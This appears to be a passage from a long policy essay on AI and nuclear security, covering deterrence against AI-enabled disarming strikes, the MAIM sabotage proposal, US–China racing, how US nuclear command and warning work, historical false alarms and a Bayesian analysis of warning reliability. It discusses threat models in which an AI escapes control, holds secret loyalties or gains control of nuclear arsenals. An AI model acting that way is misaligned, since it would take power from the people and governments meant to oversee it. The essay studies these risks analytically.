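The political scientist James Fearon contributed an essay to the same RAND volume as Brundage. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers or to build a leak-proof missile defence, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They also cite him among the sceptics who point out that a brilliant invention still has to go through procurement and production before it affects the economy. The same delay would apply to a disarming attack. Even if an AI designed an ocean-wide network of sensors in an afternoon, the attacker would still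 have to build it. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might in some respects help the defender by making nuclear weapons more likely to survive.

Fearon also questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by assumption, humans cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues read him as using this to discount the threat, and reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly conceive of a virus, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They say that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

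The comparison is a good warning against confidence, but it does not help anyone estimate the probability that a disarming attack would succeed. Humans know a good deal about how sound travels in water and how long it takes to build a fleet of sensors, and these facts would also constrain a superintelligence, though it might find a method that nobody has thought of. Much then depends on speed, because countermeasures also take time to build. Brundage argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas Cold War rivals had many years to develop a fairly stable balance. Fearon's argument is most persuasive if the defender can detect a new threat and respond before the attacker finishes building it.

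Governments that did see it coming might respond in dangerous ways. Goldstein and Salib observe that if AI-guided drones made it easy to assassinate the US president, who alone can order a launch, the United States might give more people that authority. Other countries might set up automatic retaliation. A weaker state could threaten to damage the world's climate by detonating a hidden stockpile in place, which no missile defence could stop. These measures would make a disarming attack less attractive, but Goldstein and Salib warn that they would also substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. An unsuccessful attempt to build a singleton could therefore make nuclear war more likely by frightening other governments.

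Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike might make a state quick to fire in a crisis, whether or not its rival could carry one out.

Deterrence has other limits. US nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to start a nuclear war over Ukraine would not have been credible. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a country that lost the race to AGI could lose its power to intervene abroad but still protect its own territory. In that case, the winner would dominate much of the world without becoming a singleton.

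Deterrence also does little to prevent a handover or a secret seizure. A government that gives its own arsenal to an AI is not attacking anyone, and other countries cannot threaten a plotter they don't know about. Those countries' weapons become an obstacle later, when the AI or its owners try to extend their control beyond one country.

### Deterring the attempt with sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states should stop a bid for dominance before it succeeds. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would know that if it tried to use AI to dominate the others, they would sabotage its project.

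Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the United States came close to building a superintelligence, China would have a reason to disable the project. The United States might lose control of the system, which would endanger China, or keep control and use it against China. The United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project. The possible responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that sabotage is already easy enough for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to describe the existing situation. Moving a data centre underground would not help much, because construction could take three to five times as long, would cost far more, and would give rivals years to interfere.

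Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM would need active measures to keep it stable. They want understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. They would also place large data centres far from cities, make the steps of escalation clear in advance, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. If MAIM worked, it would keep several independent powers in existence and prevent a singleton, at least for a time. Hendrycks and colleagues see it as a temporary standoff that would give governments a reason to agree on ways to verify what their rivals were building.

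The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A nuclear attack is a single event that is hard to mistake, and the victim retaliates afterwards. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival's research programme succeeds, while the danger is still growing gradually. The threat of sabotage is useless if the state waits too long, but if it acts early, it may attack a nuclear-armed country over a project that was never going to work. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could easily disagree about whether a project had become intolerable.

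Rendall and colleagues also question whether sabotage would work. Experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a major AI programme. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also makes threats of sabotage less believable. In the long run, better algorithms may let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which might leave no obvious target.

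They make an exception for a rival that was visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. A government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it expected to be at its rival's mercy within months. Brundage is more worried. He thinks that if a state believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even with incomplete information. MAIM would therefore be under the most strain when misjudging the other side was most dangerous.

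### The dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. First, a country that starts the race may lose it. Second, the race may cause a war, because it encourages governments to automate nuclear decisions and makes them unsure of the balance of power or afraid that it is shifting. The race would also increase the chance of a confrontation over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Third, the winner may lose control of its AI, which could then end up at the top of the world order.

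A race would make all three routes to nuclear control easier. It would add to the pressure to hand control to AI, leave less time to check military AI for secret loyalties, and give both countries a reason to pursue the technologies needed for a disarming attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why racing can seem rational. Supporters of a race expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The paper represents this view with a simple game between two countries. Each receives 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives nothing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

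Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this view underestimates the risks of racing and may overestimate the prize. If the danger of losing control reduces the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2, and the value of racing together from 2 to 1, restraint becomes the better response to a rival that holds back, because mutual restraint is worth 3 points. Racing is still the better response to a rival that races. The country that stays out would also lose something, since an AI that escaped control could harm everyone. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and argue that each country can influence what the other does.

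Each government's beliefs about the other therefore matter a great deal. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell some of its advanced chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a country racing for world domination. A secret Chinese programme could look the same from outside. But if American leaders act as though the race has begun, China may feel forced to join it.

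Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control, arguing in 2024 that the United States should race to gain a lead long enough to slow down and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that his argument seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and would then accept American terms or lose to American forces in a war that did tolerable harm. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, the danger Forethought describes.

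Competition may also lead officials to accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test in 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments racing to build superintelligence might accept a more than one in ten chance of losing control because defeat by a rival seemed worse.

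Rendall and colleagues hope that governments will share research on keeping AI under control even if they cannot agree on anything else. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the devices did not make Soviet warheads more powerful. Methods for controlling AI may be harder to share, because an AI that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to an army.

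## How nuclear command works and where AI enters it

A government that brought AI into its nuclear forces would probably start with the sensors, computers and radio links that support the people who decide whether to launch, rather than with the decision itself. In the United States, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of an estimated 250 ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out that most of these systems also support conventional forces. They acknowledge that secrecy forced them to infer part of what they say about AI.

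In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces the president's sole authority over nuclear use to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948 and the Defense Department reaffirmed in November 2024.

### The thirty-minute clock

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline of how the US government would use that time. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and his timeline is one expert's estimate, not an official schedule. It involves the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs with Canada to warn of attack, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the US nuclear forces.

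| Minutes after launch | What happens, in Blair's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that North America faces a nuclear attack |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call the available advisers |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
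| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to think after the first briefing. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect a president to have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, gives a longer window of 18 to 28 minutes because he includes the time taken by the warning as well as the decision. He subtracts only the time needed to launch, which he puts at 2 minutes for land-based missiles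 and 12 for submarines.

Missiles from a submarine near the US coast could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. If every step took as long as Blair estimates, the first warheads would explode while the president was still deliberating. Blair also thinks that stealthy cruise missiles from nearby submarines would probably reach their targets undetected.

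Much of the time pressure comes from the land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy in their silos. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls the option of firing them before the incoming warheads arrive "launch under attack". The submarines don't face the same deadline. In Blair's timeline they start firing several minutes after the first Russian warheads explode, and bombers release their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. A president can always withhold the order and keep gathering information, as the Institute for Defense Analyses notes, though waiting could leave the country worse off if the attack destroyed its weapons or disabled its command system.

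### Detecting and confirming an attack

The first evidence of a launch comes from infrared satellites. A missile's engines burn for only four to seven minutes, and by minute four the warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. Ground radars have not detected anything by then.

US procedure calls for two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as heat and radar, to confirm an attack. Saltini and colleagues write that the system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Blair's timeline, however, the president is already in the conference when the radars first detect the missiles. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, also suggests that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. These accounts are compatible if the two-sensor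 rule applies to confirming an attack but not to the first call to the president. In that case, an error in processing satellite data could draw the president into an emergency several minutes before radar could reveal the error.

Nuclear command has used automation for decades. Hays describes a US air defence network of the 1950s that used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. By the 1970s, software picked out missile exhaust from the background in satellite data. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call today's warning software rule-based AI. It applies fixed criteria to sensor data and passes any launch it identifies to human operators, who check the result. The same input always produces the same output, which makes the software easier to test. Mishra and Reiner say nuclear planners have historically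 preferred systems they can predict and verify.

Machine learning finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. It might be better at telling a missile from space debris or sunlight reflecting off a cloud, and a warhead from a decoy. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data. NORAD has gone further with Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Pathfinder is Mishra and Reiner's most specific example of newer AI in North American warning. They report that the data used to be in separate systems, and that operators can now assess threats faster because they see it all in one picture.

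The Pentagon will have more reason to use machine learning as it adds many smaller satellites to the few large ones it has relied on for missile warning. General John Hyten, a former STRATCOM commander, called the large ones "big, fat, juicy targets". A bigger constellation is harder to destroy, but it produces more data, of uneven quality. The existing infrared satellites have passed nuclear certification, a formal process to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended even during an attack. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from newer satellites without that certification, and how they could be sure of AI software that combines data from both.

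The most obvious danger is a false alarm, which would put the president under time pressure to decide on a response. A missed launch would leave the president with minutes less to decide. Software could also detect a real attack but describe it wrongly. Suppose it predicted that missiles aimed at a single airbase were heading for the US missile fields. The president might then fire the land-based missiles to avoid losing them, even though they were not in danger. If one AI model combined the satellite and radar data before any person examined them, a flaw in the model could make the two sensors appear to agree.

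### The conference and the choice

If confidence is medium or high, officers bring the president into an emergency conference by telephone or video. Saltini and colleagues describe the Pentagon's National Military Command Center as one of the hubs where officials check the alert. The Congressional Research Service lists the Secretary of Defense among those who would take part. Blair says about ten other senior advisers and commanders would join in time if all went well, though sometimes it has not in exercises and real events. They would speak only if the president asked for their views. The STRATCOM commander has about a minute to describe the threat, explain the options and their consequences (mainly how many Russian civilians each would kill), and recommend one.

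Planners have prepared most of these options in advance, and a military aide carries the war plans in a briefcase known as the football. Saltini and colleagues report that command centres already use software to present options and their consequences quickly. AI versions are at an earlier stage. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that the military was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

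Cotton later gave the example of a president asking for something new, and said he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. This would make little difference in a half-hour emergency, when there is only time for prepared options. It would matter more in a slower crisis, such as a conventional war in which the president wanted a limited strike that nobody had planned. Staff would also have less time to notice a mistake in an option produced in minutes.

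In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, proposes that AI should also predict how an enemy would respond. He imagines a model of Chinese leaders that estimates how China would react if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. In his example, the model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

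Peters made these numbers up as an illustration, but real ones would be hard to test because nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other. He argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an enemy's behaviour better than people can. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how to establish whether it can. Human advisers are guessing too, and Peters would treat the model as only one input. Still, disagreement between advisers can alert a president to uncertainty, whereas a figure of 2% doesn't show how little evidence may support it.

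Mistakes at this stage are particularly dangerous because the later checks are not meant to catch them. Once the president has chosen, officers and crews check whether the order is genuine. They cannot tell whether a program underestimated the deaths by a factor of ten or left out the option of waiting.

Human staff can steer a president in the same way. Knight-Boyle describes a memo by General Leslie Groves, the director of the atomic bomb project, that President Harry Truman read in April 1945, less than two weeks after taking office. Groves assumed in the opening sentence that the United States would use the bomb, and later named Japan as the target. Some historians conclude that Truman inherited this decision rather than making it. An AI system that drafted a president's options could have similar influence, though Truman at least had Groves in the room and could have asked him to defend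 his assumptions.

### From the president's order to the launch

The president gives the order using codes from a card known as the biscuit, and the Pentagon checks them. Blair allows half a minute for this step. Its best-known failures involved misplaced codes, not computers. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI later found the card in the rubbish.

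Hays suggests that AI might strengthen authentication or spot anomalies, but this is only an idea for now. A code is either right or wrong, whereas software that judged whether a caller seemed to be the president would add uncertainty. It could reject a real president or accept an impostor. Congress addressed this danger in the 2025 defence act, with a policy statement that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities.

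The Pentagon then formats the order as an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text about half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen option, the launch time, and the codes that crews need to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Pre-programmed software already helps officers compose the message. It goes out over several channels at once, including satellites, ordinary radio, and very-low-frequency signals, which can penetrate seawater to reach submerged submarines. If an attack has destroyed ground stations, aircraft can relay the message.

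Major General Ty Neuman, a senior planner at the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, wants AI to find the fastest and most secure path for such messages. He told a 2025 conference that an enemy might have compromised some of the routes, and that a human operator could not tell which were safe. This is a plan for the next generation of NC3, and TWZ does not describe a working system. It also departs from the present method, which sends the message on many paths and so avoids having to choose one. AI could safely add routes when the usual ones failed. If it also closed routes it judged unsafe, one mistake could stop a valid order or keep it from reaching part of the force. Hays warns that automatic rerouting could bypass important decision-makers and unintentionally shift authority to other people.

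Blair says he knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Crews on submarines, on bombers and in missile launch centres use their own codes to check each message. At least two people have to act together to launch, and no one person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most US weapons also have electronic locks called permissive action links.

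Hays thinks AI could monitor these locks and the condition of the weapons, but he notes that the locks are meant to slow a launch so that people have time to intervene. AI that made this step faster would remove some of that protection. This step is also the last chance to stop a land-based missile, because nobody can recall or disable one after launch, although bombers can be recalled.

### Planning and upkeep between crises

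Most of the work of nuclear command happens when no missile is in the air. Analysts watch for signs that a rival is preparing to attack. Mishra and Reiner report that analysts use computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to monitor mobile launchers and submarines. Other software can search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. None of these tools would start the thirty-minute clock, but they could affect how officers interpret a warning. If software wrongly reported that Russia was dispersing its mobile missiles, officers would be more inclined to believe a doubtful satellite detection an hour later.

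Planners also maintain databases of targets. Traditional software calculates trajectories and builds strikes from fixed flight profiles. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to produce and rank alternative strikes continuously as new intelligence arrives, with officers approving each change. This forecast is based partly on the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which names "adaptive nuclear planning" as one of the main functions of NC3. A wrongly identified target could remain in a plan for months, giving reviewers time to find it, but if they missed it, a president with seven minutes to choose a plan would not have time to catch the error.

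Commanders need to know which of their weapons are ready, and automated systems already report this without anyone asking each unit. Hays proposes that after a nuclear attack, AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to estimate which forces had survived. If the software wrongly reported that most of the submarines had been destroyed, the president might fire the remaining weapons for fear of losing them too.

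Using AI for maintenance carries less risk. Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force told the conference where Neuman spoke that AI could use past data to predict problems and plan upgrades, and Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the existing uses. Hays classes it as low risk because a mistake would have little direct effect on strategy. That is true of a mistake about a single antenna, but several backup links could fail together if the same model overlooked the same fault in equipment at every site.

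Cyber defence is the use with the most recent evidence. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) say that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity is continuing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been developing software that defends important networks by itself, and Hays thinks such tools could detect an intrusion and restore communications faster than people could. But they could also disconnect a healthy link during a crisis, and officers might take the silence as an attack. AI also gives intruders a new target, since they could tamper with its training data.

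### The military's reasons

Officers who want AI in NC3 often cite the amount of data first. Cotton said in November 2024 that AI would let them use terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor". He wanted it to help with surveillance material and with tracking the condition of his forces. The argument is good for those tasks because staff usually have time to check some of the results against the original data.

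Neuman's main reason was speed, and he said that the United States would lose if it did not consider AI. Speed is a weaker argument in the half-hour emergency. In Blair's timeline, the satellites transmit their data instantly, and people spend the minutes assessing the warning, making calls, thinking, checking codes, and waiting for the missiles to come within range of the radars. AI cannot shorten that wait. Hays thinks AI could help by making the early data clearer, so that more people could confer for longer. This would work only if commanders gave the extra minutes to the president instead of asking for an earlier decision.

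Officers and analysts are also considering AI because the equipment is old. Much of US NC3 dates from the Cold War, and the military has to replace it without switching the system off. Saltini and colleagues see the replacement programme as an opportunity to build AI into the whole network. Age alone does not justify adding AI, since an old radio needs replacing whether or not the new one contains it. But digital equipment and larger satellite constellations produce more data, which strengthens the case for using AI to process it.

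Neuman acknowledged that AI is only as good as its data and said that a human must stay in the loop because corrupted data might otherwise go unnoticed. A person who sees only the AI's conclusion would not notice the corruption either, so the safeguard requires someone with access to the original data or another source, and enough time to check it.

### How far adoption has gone

Mishra and Reiner see AI gaining momentum in US nuclear command. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, but in 2025 STRATCOM told Congress that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that advanced AI is already entering NC3. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence, because the companies described that work as research and nuclear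 risk assessment, and the laboratories do not run the warning and command network.

Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear AI "is clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. This is compatible with what Mishra and Reiner found, since STRATCOM can talk more about AI every year while the rest of the department focuses on other uses. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

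This is less reassuring than it seems, because nuclear decisions also depend on systems outside NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, warns that AI is arriving through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. These areas overlap heavily with the Pentagon's current priorities as Scharre and Depp describe them. An intelligence tool that the Pentagon bought for conventional war could shape what a president believes about an enemy's intentions without passing a nuclear certification test. The paper does not name particular tools in use, but the route it describes is plausible, especially since many US systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

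The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct regular, independent fail-safe reviews of how its nuclear systems could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. It argues that these reviews must now cover AI, because they have traditionally relied on the assumption that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

Much less is certain about Russia and China. Hays tells US planners to expect both countries to build increasingly sophisticated AI into their nuclear command systems. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia, like the United States, has a vast network that is decades old (Perimeter, the Soviet system for automatic retaliation, dates from the same era). China's is much simpler and has less old equipment to work around, so China could introduce new technology faster. Neither source identifies an AI system in service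 in either country. Outside analysts have to infer a good deal even about the United States, where generals discuss their plans in public.

India and Pakistan concentrate command in fewer places, close to their political leaders. Saltini and colleagues say this raises concern about single points of failure. If either country introduced AI at one of those centres, a wrong output could reach the leadership with fewer people able to question it first.

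## Why warning of a nuclear attack is hard to automate

A missile-warning system has to catch every launch, and sensors sensitive enough to do that also react to many other things. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report that between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about events that did not look threatening. They held another 147, roughly two a week, about detections that might have meant an attack on North America. Four times they called in senior commanders to assess the threat. They never held the last-stage conference, which would have included the president.

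Warning work therefore consists almost entirely of deciding that a signal is not an attack. Software would have to make the same decision, so how people have made it matters for automation.

### Four false alarms

The US radar station at Thule, in Greenland, had been in service for only a few days when it set off an alarm on 5 October 1960. At NORAD the alarm reached level five, then the highest. Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radar network, attributes the alarm to the rising moon. The radar had two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and the moon entered the upper beam 20 minutes after the lower one, far longer than a missile would take. NORAD staff treated the alarm as false because the computers, which were meant to calculate where missiles would land, predicted no impacts. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command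 and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, give the same cause for the alarm and the same reason NORAD dismissed it.

Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, adds that the radar data indicated an attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Ray gives the alarm level but no certainty figure, so it is safer to omit the 99.9 percent.

The Air Force had asked for a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but did not mention the moon. Thule had also opened without the tracking radar that was meant to reduce false alarms, because money was short.

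On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

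NORAD was using its warning computers to test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists repeats the popular version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for such tests, but was refused the money. It built a separate test site afterwards, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

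The records conflict on how quickly NORAD recognized that the alarm was false. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. But according to another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens.

The third alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD told the command by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater trace the error to a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack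 report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

Officers recognised the mistake within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and command posts were seeing different numbers. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD paper from that July, records that totals such as 200 and 2,000 suddenly appeared. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error. The fault returned on 6 June while staff were trying to reproduce it. The Secretary of Defense later told Carter that NORAD could not get the 46-cent chip to fail again under test.

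The Soviet alarm of September 1983 is the best known of the four and has the weakest documentation. It came at a dangerous time. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a US intelligence advisory board later concluded that Washington might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year. In the usual account, which depends heavily on Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's later interviews, he was on duty when a new satellite system showed a handful of American missiles approaching. He reported a malfunction, partly because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with so few. Ground radars then detected nothing. The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. These details deserve less weight than the main facts of the American alarms, which official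 inquiries support.

In these cases, the number of screens showing an attack was very little evidence that it was real. In 1979 the simulation entered the NORAD system that fed the other command centres, so the four centres' screens were only one piece of evidence. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that the attack did not look like a local glitch because it appeared at all four centres. In June 1980 the screens disagreed, which helped reveal the fault.

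### How much an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once an alarm has sounded. If A is an attack on a given day and W is a warning, then

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)].

The numbers that follow are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. A satellite system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years. When it sounds the alarm, the probability of an attack is

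(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The satellite system is right on 99.99% of quiet days, but quiet days are so common that its false alarms would greatly outnumber attacks. In a million days there would be about one attack and about 100 false alarms, so only one alarm in 101 would be real.

A radar system with the same error rates could be added as a check. If the two systems fail independently, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and when both give an alarm, the probability of an attack is about 99%. But if one in ten of the satellite system's false alarms is matched by a false alarm from the radar, perhaps because the same computer processes both sets of data, joint false alarms become a thousand times more common and the probability of an attack falls to about 9%.

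| Which systems sound the alarm (invented rates) | Real attacks detected per million days | False alarms per million days | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite only | about 1 | 100 | about 1% |
| Satellite and radar, independent | about 1 | 0.01 | about 99% |
| Satellite and radar, one in ten false alarms shared | about 1 | 10 | about 9% |

A satellite system with a tenth as many false alarms, but no radar to check it, would also give about 9%. So a government whose new satellite software cut false alarms to a tenth, but which lost the independent check, would be much worse off than before.

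The invented false-alarm rate is generous. Officers called four threat assessment conferences in the 547 days that Hart and Goldwater examined, and none concerned an attack. One, in March 1980, followed real Soviet launches. In a White House memo, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) says that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and that the conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If a system gave false alarms as often as officers called these conferences, and the chance of an attack was still one in a million, only about one alarm in 7,300 would mean an attack.

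The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a satellite alarm meant a 1% probability of attack in calm times, the same alarm would mean about 91% in a crisis that raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand. Nobody can measure that daily chance, so officers and presidents have to judge it from what they know of the political situation. Agahi points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that AI may lack the context needed to tell whether a launch is a real threat. An accurate judgement that war is likely also makes a false alarm more convincing. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had coincided with serious tension or Soviet missile tests.

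### Learning from attacks that have never happened

No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so a machine-learning model would have no real examples of one to learn from. It would, however, have plenty of test launches. Wainstein and colleagues report that one radio-based warning system detected 198 of the 210 long-range missiles that the Soviet Union tested in 1966 and 1967, or 94%. A modern developer could train software on similar records and measure how well it detected launches it had not seen before, but this would not show whether it could recognize an attack.

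Developers would have to use simulated attacks instead, and these reflect what their designers expect an enemy to do. An enemy might attack differently, or might study those expectations and avoid them. A model trained on simulations could also mistake one for a real attack. If NORAD had trained an AI model on its own simulations and connected it to the warning display in 1979, the model would probably have classified the attack as real with high confidence, because the display showed exactly what it was trained to recognise. The aide's third call reassured Brzezinski because it was about sensors that the simulation had not reached.

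The developers also have to choose how many of the training examples should be attacks. If they choose half, the software learns to treat an attack as being as likely as a quiet day. Given the satellite alarm in the calculation above, it would put the probability of an attack at 99.99% instead of 1%. The developers could easily correct this if they knew the true daily chance of an attack.

Events that designers didn't anticipate can also cause false alarms. Besides the moon, Ray lists false alarms from vehicles driving near the Thule antennas, equipment used to maintain the receivers, and satellites and their debris. In October 1979 a radar mistook an old rocket falling out of orbit for a missile. GAO concluded that such errors could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

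Software with fixed rules has this problem too, but engineers can usually find the rule that failed and change it, as they did by filtering out echoes from the moon. A learned model may have no single rule to change, and retraining it on the new case can alter how it handles others. It may also assign an unfamiliar input to a familiar category with high confidence. Developers can add a check for inputs that differ from the training data, but they cannot test that check against every unfamiliar input.

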